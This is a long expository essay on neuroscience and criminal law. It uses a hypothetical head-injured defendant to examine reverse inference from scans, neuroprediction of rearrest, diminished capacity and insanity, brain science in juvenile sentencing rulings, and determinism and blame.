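Suppose a brain region is active in 80% of trials in which people are afraid and in 40% of other trials, and that before looking at the scan, fear is as likely as not. In 200 trials, 100 would involve fear, and the region would be active in 80 of those. It would also be active in 40 of the other 100. Fear would therefore be present in 80 of the 120 trials with activity, or 67%. The scan raises the probability of fear from 50% to 67%, which is useful but far from proof. If the probability had been 10% to begin with, the same activity would raise it only to 18%.

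So the inference depends on how often the region is active when people are *not* afraid, and many regions are active very often. The New York Times once published an article claiming that people love their iPhones. Part of its evidence was that the sound or sight of the phones activated the insula, which the article associated with love and compassion. Yarkoni, in *the New York Times blows it big time on brain imaging*, quotes the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack's reply that the front of the insula is active in nearly a third of all imaging studies. Activity there is compatible with love, but also with disgust, pain and many other things.

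The anterior cingulate cortex, part of the medial frontal cortex, poses the same problem. Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger argued from a large database of imaging studies that the upper part of this region is "selective for pain". Yarkoni, who built the database, replied in *Still not selective* that the data do not support their main conclusions. Other researchers link the region to noticing errors, choosing between responses and controlling emotion. An expert who reported low activity there in a defendant would still have to show which of these abilities was weak.

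Nobody scanned Doyle's brain when he threw the punch in the car park, so there is no activity from that moment to interpret. If a laboratory now showed him pictures of knives and recorded a strong response in a region linked to fear, the result would show how he responds to pictures a year after the fall. The court would also need a starting estimate of how likely he was to have been afraid when he threw the punch, which would have to come from witnesses and from Doyle himself. With good enough witnesses, the scan would add very little.

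### From group averages to one person

In a hypothetical population, violent men score 95 on average on a measure of frontal grey matter and other men score 100. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A large study would easily detect this difference, but about 31% of the non-violent men would score below 95, and about 31% of the violent men would score above 100. If Doyle scored 94, that score would be only about 1.2 times as common among violent men as among the others, so it would be very weak evidence that he is violent.

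Functional scans can also be unreliable for comparing people. A task can activate the same region in nearly everyone, but the order of people from most to least activation can change each time they do it. Duke Today (2020) reports a reanalysis led by Ahmad Hariri, a neuroscientist who had done much of this kind of research himself. It found that fMRI during a task works well for locating the brain structures a group of people use, but poorly for drawing conclusions about any one person's brain.

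Haveman, Jin and van Dongen (2026), in *Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare*, call the step from group results to a conclusion about one person the group-to-individual inference problem. They acknowledge that it also affects the risk assessment tools that courts already use. It therefore can't be a reason to reject only brain evidence. Insurers and doctors also reason from groups, and they are right to do so when the person belongs to the group and they know nothing more specific about him.

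Choosing the group is difficult because Doyle belongs to several, and each would give a different figure. He could be grouped with men who have a brain injury, middle-aged men with no criminal record, or men who have hit three people in a year. The last group is probably the most informative, though no study reports a rate for people exactly like him.

### Predicting who will be arrested again

Neuroprediction uses brain measurements to estimate how likely a person is to offend. In the best-known attempt, *Neuroprediction of future rearrest*, Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues (2013) scanned 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release. Each man watched letters flash on a screen and had to press a button for X but not for K. Because 84% of the letters were X's, pressing became a habit, and the men wrongly pressed for about a quarter of the K's. The researchers measured how strongly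 the anterior cingulate cortex responded to these errors, then tracked the men for an average of almost three years.

Men with relatively low activity had about twice the odds of rearrest, after the researchers adjusted for age, psychopathy scores, drug and alcohol problems and the number of errors on the task. The study was well designed in some respects. The team chose the region in advance, used a separate group of 102 healthy adults to locate it precisely, and tested a second frontal region as a control, which did not predict rearrest. Such a forecast also doesn't depend on reverse inference, because low activity can predict rearrest whatever it means psychologically.

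The men's outcomes overlapped heavily despite the doubled odds. The researchers split the men by brain activity into two halves of 48. During the follow-up, 60% of the lower half (about 29 men) and 46% of the upper half (about 22 men) were rearrested. Predicting rearrest for everyone in the lower half and no one in the upper half would have been correct for about 55 of the 96 men, or 57%. Predicting rearrest for all 96 would have been correct for about 51, or 53%.

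A model also tends to predict more accurately for the people whose data it was fitted to than for anyone else. Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, therefore reanalysed the data using cross-validation. He and Jeanette Mumford fitted the model to 90% of the men, tested it on the remaining 10%, rotated the groups until every man had been tested, and repeated this 100 times. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score was 0.214 without brain data and 0.207 with it. Adding the men's ages, which are easy to find out, brought it to 0.203. Poldrack concluded that the scans carried information about rearrest, but exceedingly little.

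Follow-up studies have not changed this picture much. *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest* (Steele, Claus and colleagues, 2015) added EEG recordings for 45 of the original men, so it was not an independent test. Haveman and colleagues give the accuracy of the extended method as 78%. Even in a fair test, a result of 78% on 45 people would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 66% to 90%. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) warns that brain-imaging researchers often underestimate such margins of error. Allen's dissertation, *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, which Aharoni supervised, tested the error-monitoring model on 290 men and 248 women and found modest support. The effect may well be real, but it is small, and most of the evidence for it comes from the same circle of researchers.

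Machine learning has produced more complex models, but not yet a dependable test. In *Machine learning for violence prediction* (July 2026), Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues reviewed 40 models that predict violence from information such as criminal and medical records. They excluded models based only on biological data because they wanted models that might be useful in practice. They judged 82% of the studies to be at high risk of bias. Only three studies had tested a model on people from another place or period, and half of the models were built with fewer than ten violent people for each variable considered, so they could easily fit chance patterns in their samples.

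Any brain measure also has to improve on predictions made from ordinary information. Such predictions are often judged by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* lists earlier machine-learning studies with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.82. Knowing more about a person's mind does not necessarily improve prediction. *Clarifying the relationship between mental illness and recidivism using machine learning* found that, in an American prison sample, information about mental illness and substance use added nothing to predictions based on crimes and demographic facts. Haveman and colleagues are more hopeful about biology, reporting accuracies of 65–75% for current tools and up to 82% for models that include brain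 measures. However, accuracies from different samples are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the proportion of people who reoffend.

### What a positive result means

A test's sensitivity is the share of reoffenders it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-reoffenders it clears. Suppose both are 70%, which would be respectable in this field, and the base rate is 10%, so 100 out of 1,000 people will reoffend.

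| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | 270 | 340 |
| Cleared | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 340 people, and 70 of them reoffend, which is 21%, far fewer than the word "flagged" suggests. A court that detained everyone flagged would lock up nearly four people who would not have reoffended for every one who would, and would release 30 who go on to reoffend. The test still has some value, since only about 5% of the people it clears reoffend. It could help a probation service decide whom to visit first.

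If half the group were going to reoffend, the same test would flag 500 people, of whom 350, or 70%, would reoffend. The proportion of correct flags therefore depends on the base rate as much as on the scanner. In the New Mexico study, about half the men were rearrested for something, but only nine of the 96 were rearrested for a violent offence, which is close to the 10% in the example. A test that predicts crime in general tolerably well can still be wrong about most of the people it flags as violent.

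Suppose adding a brain scan raised both sensitivity and specificity to 75%. The test would catch 75 reoffenders instead of 70 and wrongly flag 225 people instead of 270. That is an improvement, though three out of four people flagged would still not reoffend. Someone would have to decide whether the improvement was worth a thousand scans.

Low base rates also make overall accuracy misleading. The test in the table is right about 700 people, whereas a rule that nobody will reoffend would be right about 900 but identify no reoffenders. Romero-Martínez, Beser and colleagues (2024) provide a real example in *The role of intimate partner violence perpetrators' resting state functional connectivity*. They scanned 53 men convicted of violence against a partner while the men lay at rest, and reported that certain connections between brain regions predicted reoffending. Their classification had an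 accuracy of 0.75, but its precision for reoffenders was zero, meaning it did not correctly identify any of them.

### Doyle's scan

The scan of Doyle easily passes the first check, because scar tissue is stable and a second radiologist would almost certainly find it. The scan cannot show exactly when the scars formed, so his lawyer will want the hospital records from the fall.

The evidence that the injury caused his violence is fairly good, though weaker than in the schoolteacher's case. The timing fits, but doctors can't remove the scars to see whether the violence stops. A fall can also leave a man in pain, short of sleep or money, and his first assault was over a loan. Relatives and colleagues who knew him before and after the injury could help the court decide whether he was already changing when the violence began, or was coping with some new trouble.

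The published imaging research gives little help with the third check. Aharoni and colleagues accepted only men without traumatic brain injury, and Romero-Martínez and colleagues excluded men with brain damage, so a risk score from either study would not be reliable for Doyle. Examining Doyle himself would be better. A neuropsychologist could test how well he can stop himself from making a habitual response, but errors on the button-pressing task in the New Mexico study did not predict rearrest once the researchers had allowed for other factors.

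On the fourth check, the scan helps to explain the change in Doyle but adds very little to a forecast if the court knows about the other two assaults. It may not know, because neither victim went to the police, and a risk tool that counts convictions would score Doyle as having a clean record. His lawyer then has an awkward choice about whether to tell the court, because Doyle's repeated assaults since the fall are the best evidence both that the injury changed him and that he will hit someone again.

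## Translating brain evidence into the law's questions

The scan alone will not settle anything the court has to decide, whatever Doyle's lawyer says about the earlier assaults, because no crime or defence is defined by scar tissue. The court must decide whether Doyle acted at all, whether he had the mens rea for the crime, and whether he was insane. If it convicts him, it must also decide whether the injury should reduce his sentence. An expert has to connect the scarring to one of these questions, and the connection is different for each.

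### A person who acts for reasons

Stephen Morse, a lawyer and psychologist, explains what such a connection requires in *Avoiding Irrational NeuroLaw Exuberance* (2011). Laws are meant to guide people, Morse argues, and a rule against assault can do that only if people can understand it and treat it as a reason not to hit anyone. Criminal law therefore presupposes folk psychology. It assumes that people can act for reasons and are rational by ordinary common-sense standards, but not that they always deliberate or reason well.

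Morse derives the excuses from this picture. Young children and some people with mental disorders have an excuse because they lack the general capacity to grasp good reasons and act on them. Others have an excuse because of compulsion. If a gunman threatens to kill a woman unless she kills someone else, and she does it, she has acted intentionally, but the law may excuse her because most people would find that threat extremely hard to resist.

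Morse uses the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for the belief that behaviour is excused because it has a cause. All behaviour has causes, including causes in the brain, so if having a cause were enough to excuse it, nobody would be responsible for anything. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but no court applies it.

Even an abnormal cause does not by itself excuse an act. Morse imagines a man whose paranoia makes him constantly scan his surroundings for danger. He spots a real threat that nobody else would have noticed and defends himself with proportionate force. His paranoia helped cause his use of force, but that force was justified. If the paranoia had instead given him a delusion that someone was about to attack, he might have been legally insane.

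Doyle is somewhere between these two men. The driver, the moving hand and the object in it were all real, and Doyle was wrong only about what the object was. Sane people sometimes mistake a phone for a weapon. To support this kind of excuse, an expert would have to show that the injury had seriously damaged Doyle's ability to tell whether he was in danger, not just that it contributed to one mistake.

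### Whether Doyle acted

Most crimes require a voluntary act, which Morse defines roughly as an intentional bodily movement made in a reasonably integrated state of consciousness. A spasm is not an act, because the person's desires and beliefs don't explain it. Doyle would not have committed an assault if his arm had jerked during a seizure and broken the driver's jaw.

Head injuries can cause epilepsy, so Doyle's lawyer might order an EEG. An abnormal recording would make a seizure somewhat more plausible, but it could not show that Doyle had one in the car park. His behaviour is strong evidence that he did not. He was in the middle of a quarrel, he punched a man on the jaw, and he remembers why he did it. A seizure defence would also contradict his own story that he threw the punch because of a knife, since it would mean that his arm jerked involuntarily.

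Sleep raises harder cases because sleeping people can do complicated things. Kenneth Parks attacked his parents-in-law, apparently while asleep, and a Canadian jury acquitted him of murder. In *Neuroscience and Normativity*, the philosopher William Hirstein (2021) uses the case to answer Morse and other critics of *Responsible Brains*. *Responsible Brains*, which Hirstein wrote with Katrina Sifferd and Tyler Fagan, argues that responsibility depends on the brain's cognitive control network, a set of connected regions that carry out executive processes such as planning, directing attention, monitoring one's own behaviour and inhibiting impulses.

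Sleepwalkers typically carry out well-practised routines, such as making a sandwich. Killing someone is not a routine, so Hirstein infers that Parks was dreaming rather than sleepwalking in the ordinary way. People with REM behaviour disorder act out their dreams and adapt what they do to their real surroundings. One woman dreamed that her house was on fire and that firefighters were shouting at her to throw her baby out of the window, and she actually threw her baby out of a window. The executive processes seem to be inactive during dreams, so Hirstein concludes that Parks was not responsible.

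Morse also thinks Parks could not apply good reasons to what he was doing, but describes the case differently. Parks attended to his surroundings and completed several intricate tasks, which looks like executive functioning. According to Morse, he had lost the ability to monitor himself. Hirstein replies that self-monitoring is an executive process.

This disagreement matters because Hirstein would hold Parks much more culpable if he had been an ordinary sleepwalker. Brain science may explain why a dreaming man has so little control over his actions, but Hirstein bases his diagnosis that Parks was dreaming on the man's behaviour that night, not on any recording of his brain.

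Hirstein adds that someone who has already hurt people during such an episode may be negligent if he does nothing to prevent another. That would be a problem for Doyle, who had hit two people before he met the driver. Even if he could not stop himself in the car park, a prosecutor could ask why he had not seen a doctor.

Hirstein's account suggests how a society that had given up talking about consciousness could still apply the voluntary-act rule. He thinks what matters is whether the executive processes have access to the right information, including the facts of the situation and the person's own values and desires. In humans, consciousness provides that access, but he allows that an intelligent alien or a robot might get it some other way, and that people might want to hold it responsible even if it had no conscious states. A court could therefore ask whether what Parks knew and wanted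 controlled his actions, without asking what he experienced that night.

### What the accused was able to intend

If Doyle acted, prosecutors still have to prove mens rea. Some crimes require only general intent, which means roughly that the person meant to do the act. Others require specific intent, a further purpose named in the crime's definition, as in assault with intent to murder. Diminished capacity is evidence that a mental disorder short of insanity prevented the accused from having the required intent. For 25 years Michigan's courts refused to hear such evidence. The Michigan Supreme Court changed the rule on 31 July 2026 in *People v Madison* (2026).

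In June 2022 Cinecca Madison, then 19, was cycling through a park with two companions. Prosecutors allege he shot them both. One died, and the other, who survived five gunshot wounds, says Madison shot them from behind, then walked up to the dying man and shot him again. About ten months earlier, a hospital had treated Madison for paranoia and hallucinations, and a community clinic later diagnosed schizophreniform disorder, which can be a precursor of schizophrenia. The state's examiner concluded that he was mentally ill at the time of the shooting but not legally insane. One defence expert agreed that he was not insane but thought the illness had affected his actions. Another said that mental illness and intellectual disability had affected how he perceived events.

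Madison's lawyers wanted to use this evidence to argue that he lacked the specific intent required for the most serious charges. The trial judge refused because of *People v Carpenter*, a 2001 decision in which the same supreme court held that Michigan's legislature had created "an all or nothing insanity defense". The court reasoned mainly that the legislature had already provided for people who are mentally ill but not insane. A jury can find such a person "guilty but mentally ill", and he then receives the same sentence as anyone else, along with psychiatric treatment. The court inferred that the legislature did not want mental illness short of insanity to reduce guilt.

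The majority in *Madison* rejected that inference. A defendant who pleads insanity admits the crime and asks the court to excuse it, and in Michigan he has to prove that he was insane. But a defendant offers evidence of diminished capacity to deny that prosecutors have proved the crime. The statutes cover only insanity pleas, so the majority saw no sign that the legislature had meant to forbid evidence of diminished capacity. Michigan courts had also admitted such evidence for decades before *Carpenter*. In a 1973 case, an appeals court held that a woman accused of murdering her newborn daughter should have been able to call experts on her state of mind.

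The court also considered whether to keep a mistaken decision for the sake of stability. It acknowledged that *Carpenter* was easy to apply but thought convenience was a poor reason to deny people a defence. It also found the all-or-nothing rule increasingly out of step with psychiatry, citing a brief in which the American Psychological Association and other groups rejected the idea that mental disorders lie along a single gradient from sanity to insanity.

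The vote was 6–1, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Justice Brian Zahra, dissenting, objected that the new rule leaves a gap in treatment. Michigan sends people acquitted as insane to a forensic hospital for evaluation, and people found guilty but mentally ill receive treatment in prison. Someone who defeats a murder charge by showing diminished capacity faces no compulsory evaluation or treatment. The majority answered that such a defendant can still be guilty of a general-intent crime and that the state can ask a court to commit him to a hospital. The gap is real, but it has little to do with whether Madison intended to kill anyone. Prosecutors have to prove that intent regardless of what treatment he would receive if they failed.

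Justices who joined the majority also had worries. Justice Noah Hood expected many more requests for psychiatric evaluations, when the state's 272-bed forensic centre already has a backlog. Chief Justice Megan Cavanagh warned that the decision does not create a "free-for-all". Trial judges must still check that the evidence bears on the specific intent in the charge, and they can exclude weak evidence that would mislead or confuse a jury. The ruling sends Madison's case back to a trial court, which can no longer rely on *Carpenter* to exclude the evidence, and leaves open the question of what he intended.

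New Jersey's courts also recognise diminished capacity and have recently ruled on it. Adam Wright points out in *Mich., NJ Rulings Show Evolving Law On Diminished Capacity* that states that accept the defence may still set different rules for litigating it, and that trial judges will have to work out when and how lawyers can introduce the evidence.

*Madison* would probably not help Doyle much. The opinion concerns mental illness and intellectual disability, not brain scans. Michigan counts an intellectual disability only if it appears before age 18, and Doyle was in his forties when he fell. His lawyer would have to argue that the injury left him with a mental illness, which Michigan defines as a substantial disorder of thought or mood that significantly impairs such things as judgment or behaviour. A lasting personality change might qualify.

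The lawyer would then have to connect that illness to intent. He could not do so on a charge of simple assault, because Doyle says he meant to hit the man. On a charge of assault with intent to cause serious injury, an expert could testify that Doyle lashed out before he had formed any purpose beyond stopping an attack. The scan would support this only weakly. Damage to brain areas that restrain impulses helps explain why someone acted on an intention that other people would have held back, but it does not show that he had no intention.

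### Insanity and the ability to stop

Poor restraint fits better with part of the insanity defence. Under Michigan's test, people are legally insane if mental illness or intellectual disability leaves them without substantial capacity either to appreciate what they are doing and that it is wrong, or to conform their conduct to the law. Doyle knew he was hitting a man, and nothing suggests he had forgotten that hitting people is generally wrong, so his best argument is that he could not conform his conduct to the law.

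Juries have long had to consider arguments like this. *Madison* quotes a Michigan judge's instructions to a jury in an 1886 case. The judge told the jurors not to infer an unsound mind from a man's great anger, and that a man has to curb his passions unless a disease makes him unable to. Doyle's scan helps by making it more credible that he is not just bad-tempered. The harder task is to show that he was unable to stop, not merely that he found it difficult.

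Morse doubts that brain images can contribute much to this. The law's criteria concern how people think and act, so "actions speak louder than images". Morse gives the example of a man who claims disability benefits for back pain. If he regularly exercises on a trampoline without difficulty, his back is not disabling, however dreadful his spine looks on a scan. Similarly, a person who behaves rationally in many different situations is rational, even if his brain looks abnormal. A scan is most useful when the behaviour is ambiguous, and then only if the link between image and behaviour is very strong.

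Hirstein replies that doctors can sometimes judge a person's capacities before seeing any behaviour. He imagines a man who has just had a stroke in the orbitofrontal cortex and has not yet moved. Hirstein says we already know that this man is less responsible for any harm he later does, because he has lost much of his control over it. This seems too confident, given how differently the same injury can affect two people. The man's doctors have good reason to worry about his self-control, but they do not yet know how much of it he has lost.

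Hirstein has a better example in Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. Elliot had been prudent, but after a large tumour in his orbitofrontal cortex, his decisions kept turning out badly. He still scored well on every mental test Damasio gave him. Damasio then looked at which systems the damaged area was connected to, and concluded that Elliot could no longer make quick, gut-level judgments of how risky a plan was. He and his colleagues used this knowledge of the brain to decide what to test for, and designed a gambling task that revealed the problem by measuring what Elliot could do.

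An expert could likewise use Doyle's scan to decide which of his abilities to test, and the court could give the test results more weight than the scan.

A recording of brain activity would still not show whether Doyle could have stopped. Hirstein discusses a study in which part of the prefrontal cortex became active when people resisted an urge to eat cake. The legal philosopher Michael Moore asks whether a dieter is responsible if he eats the cake and that region stays quiet. Hirstein says the dieter is responsible, assuming the region belongs to the control network, because it should have become active. So a quiet region is compatible with guilt, but it could be found either in a man who was able to stop himself and didn't or in one who was unable to.

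Doyle's behaviour when he has a strong reason to stay calm would be better evidence on that point. Suppose he argues with delivery drivers every week at the stockroom, where a punch would get him fired, and has never hit one. That would suggest he can restrain himself when the stakes are clear to him. If he has also lunged at a colleague in front of his manager, the claim that he can't stop becomes more believable.

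The court would also have to decide how much loss of control excuses someone. Morse regards this as a moral, social and political question that scientists cannot answer. Hirstein tries to give the answer a partly factual basis. He argues that inhibition has a social function shaped by evolution, much as the heart's function is to pump blood, so it can be a fact that someone's inhibition should have stopped a harmful act. Even if he is right, this shows only that Doyle's inhibition failed to perform its function, which is also true of almost anyone who punches a stranger over a parking space. The court would still have to choose how severe the underlying damage must be to excuse the failure.

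### Young offenders and the severity of punishment

A mitigating factor reduces a sentence without cancelling the conviction. It doesn't have to meet the definition of a defence, so judges can consider a much wider range of evidence. American courts have relied on brain research most openly when deciding how severely to punish young people for serious crimes. The table lists the main rulings. Life without parole means the prisoner has no prospect of release, and a sentence is mandatory if the judge has no power to choose a lighter one.

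| Ruling | Age at the time of the crime | What the court forbade |
|---|---|---|
| *Roper v. Simmons*, US Supreme Court, 2005 | Under 18 | The death penalty |
| *Graham v. Florida*, US Supreme Court, 2010 | Under 18 | Life without parole for crimes other than homicide |
| *Miller v. Alabama*, US Supreme Court, 2012 | Under 18 | Mandatory life without parole |
| *Diatchenko*, Massachusetts, 2013 | Under 18 | All life without parole |
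| *People v. Parks*, Michigan, 2022 | 18 | Mandatory life without parole |
| *Commonwealth v. Mattis*, Massachusetts, 2024 | 18 to 20 | All life without parole |
| *People v. Taylor*, Michigan, 2025 | 19 and 20 | Mandatory life without parole |

Judges have given two main reasons for these limits. Young people are less blameworthy because they are impulsive, reckless and easily influenced. They are also more likely to reform, because these traits usually fade as they grow up.

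The facts of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Mattis* (2024) show why the age of 18 came to look like an arbitrary cutoff. In 2011, Sheldon Mattis handed a gun to his friend Nyasani Watt and told him to "go handle that". Watt rode off on a bicycle and shot two people, killing one. A jury convicted both friends of first-degree murder. Watt, who fired the gun, was 17 and could apply for parole after 15 years, but Mattis had turned 18 about eight months before the shooting and could never apply.

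The court sent the case back to a trial judge to hear evidence on how the brain develops after 17. A neuroscientist and a forensic psychologist testified for Mattis, and Morse testified for the prosecution. The supreme court drew largely on findings about behaviour. People aged 18 to 20 are less able to control their impulses, and in emotionally charged situations they react more like 16- and 17-year-olds than like people of 21 or 22 and over. The court then ruled in Mattis's favour by four votes to three, as GBH's *Mass high court bans life without parole for people under 21* (2024) reports.

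The Michigan Supreme Court gave more weight to the brain itself. In *People v Taylor* (2025), it extended to 19- and 20-year-olds its ruling on 18-year-olds from three years earlier. That ruling had cited a scientific consensus that the brain is exceptionally changeable in late adolescence, and had found no meaningful difference in neurological development between 17- and 18-year-olds. Michigan did not go as far as Massachusetts, because a judge can still impose life without parole after an individual hearing if prosecutors overcome a presumption against it. Nichanian estimates in *Another State Restricts Life Sentences for Young Adults* (2025) that the decision affects nearly 600 prisoners.

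Brain research cannot determine exactly which age the law should use as a cutoff. One justice in the Michigan case would have set it at 25. After *Mattis*, an expert named Tabashneck told GBH that some brain functions do not develop until after 21, and questioned whether the ruling matched the science. Development is gradual, so any cutoff will separate people whose brains are almost the same. Legislators and judges have to choose one for other reasons, such as the need for a rule that everyone can apply.

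The courts have also limited the trend. In June 2026 a Michigan appeals panel upheld life sentences for a woman who was 20 when she took part in a fatal drive-by shooting, according to Law360's *20-Year-Old's Life Sentence Upheld By Mich. Panel* (2026). She was convicted of second-degree murder and can apply for parole. Six weeks later the state supreme court struck down a sentence of 50 to 75 years for a murder committed at 16. Michigan Public's *Michigan high court expands resentencing for youthful offenders, sets psychologist testimony rules* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that someone with such a sentence might well die before becoming eligible for parole.

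### From a class of young people to one man

These rulings rest on averages, which is less of a problem than it was for the forecasts of rearrest, because a court that forbids a punishment for everyone under 21 does not have to know whether a particular 20-year-old is immature. The problem returns when a judge holds an individual hearing. *Miller* requires the judge to consider several factors, none of which is a brain measurement: the offender's immaturity, his home and family, his part in the crime and any pressure from others, how his youth affected his dealings with police and lawyers, and his chances of rehabilitation.

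The Michigan Court of Appeals' *People v Snell* (2026) shows that such a hearing can depend on evidence about the defendant's early life. In 2022 a jury convicted Roy Snell, by then in his fifties and on dialysis, of a murder he had committed in 1983, when he was 18. His lawyer hired a firm to investigate his early life, but the witness who appeared had done little more than interview him and could not answer basic questions about his childhood. The judge described Snell's home life as "paradise" and sentenced him to life without parole.

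For the appeal, a new expert found evidence that Snell had suffered physical and emotional abuse and neglect as a child, and that doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder and major depression. In May 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing hearing because the first lawyer had failed to prepare the evidence properly. Snell's side also argued that such hearings usually include a specialist in adolescent brain development. A specialist could tell the judge about 18-year-olds in general, but nobody can now examine Snell's brain as it was in 1983, so the evidence about him in particular comes from school records, medical files and relatives' memories.

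### Whether the brain research added anything

In *Idea Technology and Ideology*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz (2021) thinks the Supreme Court didn't need research on adolescent brains to know that teenagers are immature and take risks, since every parent already knew it. He suspects that the neuroscience was still critical, and perhaps decisive, in *Roper*, because people treat an act with a cause in the brain as outside the person's control.

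Morse agrees that the research added little but doubts that it had so much influence. The briefs in *Roper* were full of brain science, but the Court cited rigorous studies of behaviour and did not cite the brain science, except perhaps by implication. Morse adds that the brain findings could not have supported the argument alone, because if adolescents behaved almost exactly like adults, it would not matter that their brains were quite different.

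The Massachusetts judges came close to conceding Schwartz's point. The chief justice wrote, in a passage quoted in CommonWealth Beacon's *No life without parole for those under 21, SJC rules*, that research had "confirmed what many know well through experience". Confirmation has some value when a court is about to overturn a statute, because judges need better grounds than their own impressions of young people. Studies of behaviour can provide those grounds more directly than brain research can.

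Hirstein offers a more substantial defence, arguing that brain research reveals which abilities are immature, which may not be obvious from watching teenagers. For example, their decisions about emotional matters lag behind their more detached reasoning, and on tests of risky choices they perform rather like Damasio's patient. Knowing this could help a legislature that wanted to set different ages for voting and for the harshest sentences. But Hirstein's evidence is teenagers' performance on tests, so it supports Morse's view that behaviour comes first.

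Schwartz proposes that courts should ask how strongly a cause is linked to the act, whether or not it lies in the brain. If only 10% of people with a certain injury or upbringing become violent, he sees no reason to stop treating them as people who act on intentions. If 80% do, there is more reason to question treating them that way. By this standard, head injury in general is a weak cause, as Fazel and colleagues' Swedish figures showed, though nobody knows the percentage for people like Doyle. Morse would object to the standard itself, because he thinks even perfect predictability does not by itself excuse an act.

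### Doyle at sentencing

The scan could help Doyle most at sentencing. His lawyer might only need to show that Doyle, who had a clean record until his forties, now finds it much harder to hold back, through no fault of his own. The lawyer would not have to prove that Doyle lacked an intention or was unable to stop.

The comparison with young offenders helps Doyle only in part. Courts treat adolescents leniently both because they are less to blame and because most of them grow out of offending. Doyle can claim only the first reason, because scar tissue does not mature and his lawyer has little evidence that any treatment will change him.

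Using an expert also carries a risk for the defence. On 30 July 2026, in a case about a young offender's resentencing, Michigan's supreme court held that if the defence relies on a psychological evaluation, prosecutors can require one by their own expert. Michigan Public reports that prosecutors may not use what they learn to build their case against a new sentence. The next day, along with *Madison*, the court adopted a rule to help prosecutors obtain experts who can answer the defence's evidence about a defendant's mental condition. A prosecution psychologist would want to know how often Doyle has lost his temper since the fall, and might talk to his brother-in-law.

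## Deciding whether blame survives a complete causal account

Experts on both sides will be filling gaps in an incomplete account of what caused Doyle's actions. A future neurologist might be able to close those gaps by tracing every step from the light leaving the driver's phone to the movement of Doyle's fist, and by showing how his genes, his upbringing and the fall had produced a brain that would respond that way. The lawyers would then have no causes left to argue about, but they could still disagree about whether Doyle deserved blame.

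The same neurologist could explain just as completely why a man with a healthy brain threw a similar punch, so if a complete account excused Doyle, it would excuse that man too.

### Determinism and desert

Determinism is the view that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, an anthology of philosophical essays, sets out the usual argument that determinism rules out freedom:

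1. If determinism is true, events before a person's birth made each of his actions inevitable.
2. If they did, he could never have acted otherwise.
3. He has free will only if he could at least sometimes have acted otherwise.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody has free will.

Many people add that nobody would then deserve blame. Incompatibilists think free will and determinism cannot both be real. Some of them, called hard determinists, reject free will, while others, called libertarians (unrelated to the political term), reject determinism. Compatibilists accept both, usually by denying step 2 or step 3.

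This argument does not refer to the brain. Roskies has pointed out that the problem does not depend on progress in neuroscience, and that it also arises for people who believe that an all-knowing, all-powerful God governs the world. Chance does not solve the problem either, because if a random event in Doyle's neurons had set off the punch, he would have had no more control over it than if the event had been inevitable.

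Neuroscience is also poorly suited to showing that determinism is true. *Will Retributivism Die and Will Neuroscience Kill It?* (Fileva and Tresan, 2015) draws on another of Roskies's points, that neurons seem to behave somewhat randomly. But neurons consist of smaller things that might follow strict laws, so the apparent randomness doesn't settle whether determinism is true. The neurologist's complete account of Doyle would illustrate step 1 in great detail, but anyone who already had a good answer to the argument would still have it.

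### What jurors might come to believe

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, offer no new argument about determinism. The two Princeton psychologists nevertheless expect brain science to transform criminal law, because of what it will do to people's moral intuitions. Their case has five premises:

1. Legal rules on responsibility require only a general capacity for rational choice, which people can have in a deterministic world.
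2. Public support for retribution depends on something more, a belief that the wrongdoer's real self stands apart from his genes, upbringing and brain and could have overruled them.
3. No such self exists.
4. Neuroscience will make this vivid to people whom philosophical arguments have never moved.
5. Law is legitimate only if it adequately reflects a society's moral intuitions, so a change in the intuitions can change the law.

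They conclude that retribution will probably give way, and should, to punishment that aims only at good results.

In the first premise, Greene and Cohen concede a great deal to Morse. They agree that, under existing law, it is a mistake to treat a cause in the brain as an excuse. Bigenwald and Chambon go further and deny that free will is a real foundation of criminal responsibility. But Greene and Cohen think people keep making the mistake because it expresses what they care about. A juror who hears about Doyle's scars wants to know whether it was really him or his brain, and the legal rules don't address that question.

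The evidence for the second premise is weaker. Greene and Cohen cite Jonathan Pincus, an expert on criminal behaviour and the brain, who compared the will to a composer and the brain to an orchestra. Either can be at fault for a bad performance, so Pincus thought a damaged brain must be partly to blame for violence. Greene and Cohen object that there is no composer apart from the orchestra. They also quote two experts on adolescence who wrote that "at least some" of the differences between teenagers and adults have a basis in the brain, which implies that the rest might not. These slips are revealing, but a loose metaphor is weak evidence even of what its author believes, and some surveys of the public support the premise while others count against it.

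Greene and Cohen also have a theory of where the belief comes from. They suggest that people have one mental system for understanding objects and another for understanding minds, and that the second treats a mind as a cause that has no cause itself. On their account, when people see the physical details of an action, they stop seeing a mind and stop blaming. In a 1944 film by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, a big triangle chases a little circle around the screen, and some viewers call the triangle a bully. The film shows how readily people see intentions, but it doesn't show that they think intentions have no cause, since a viewer could call the triangle a bully and still think that something made it one.

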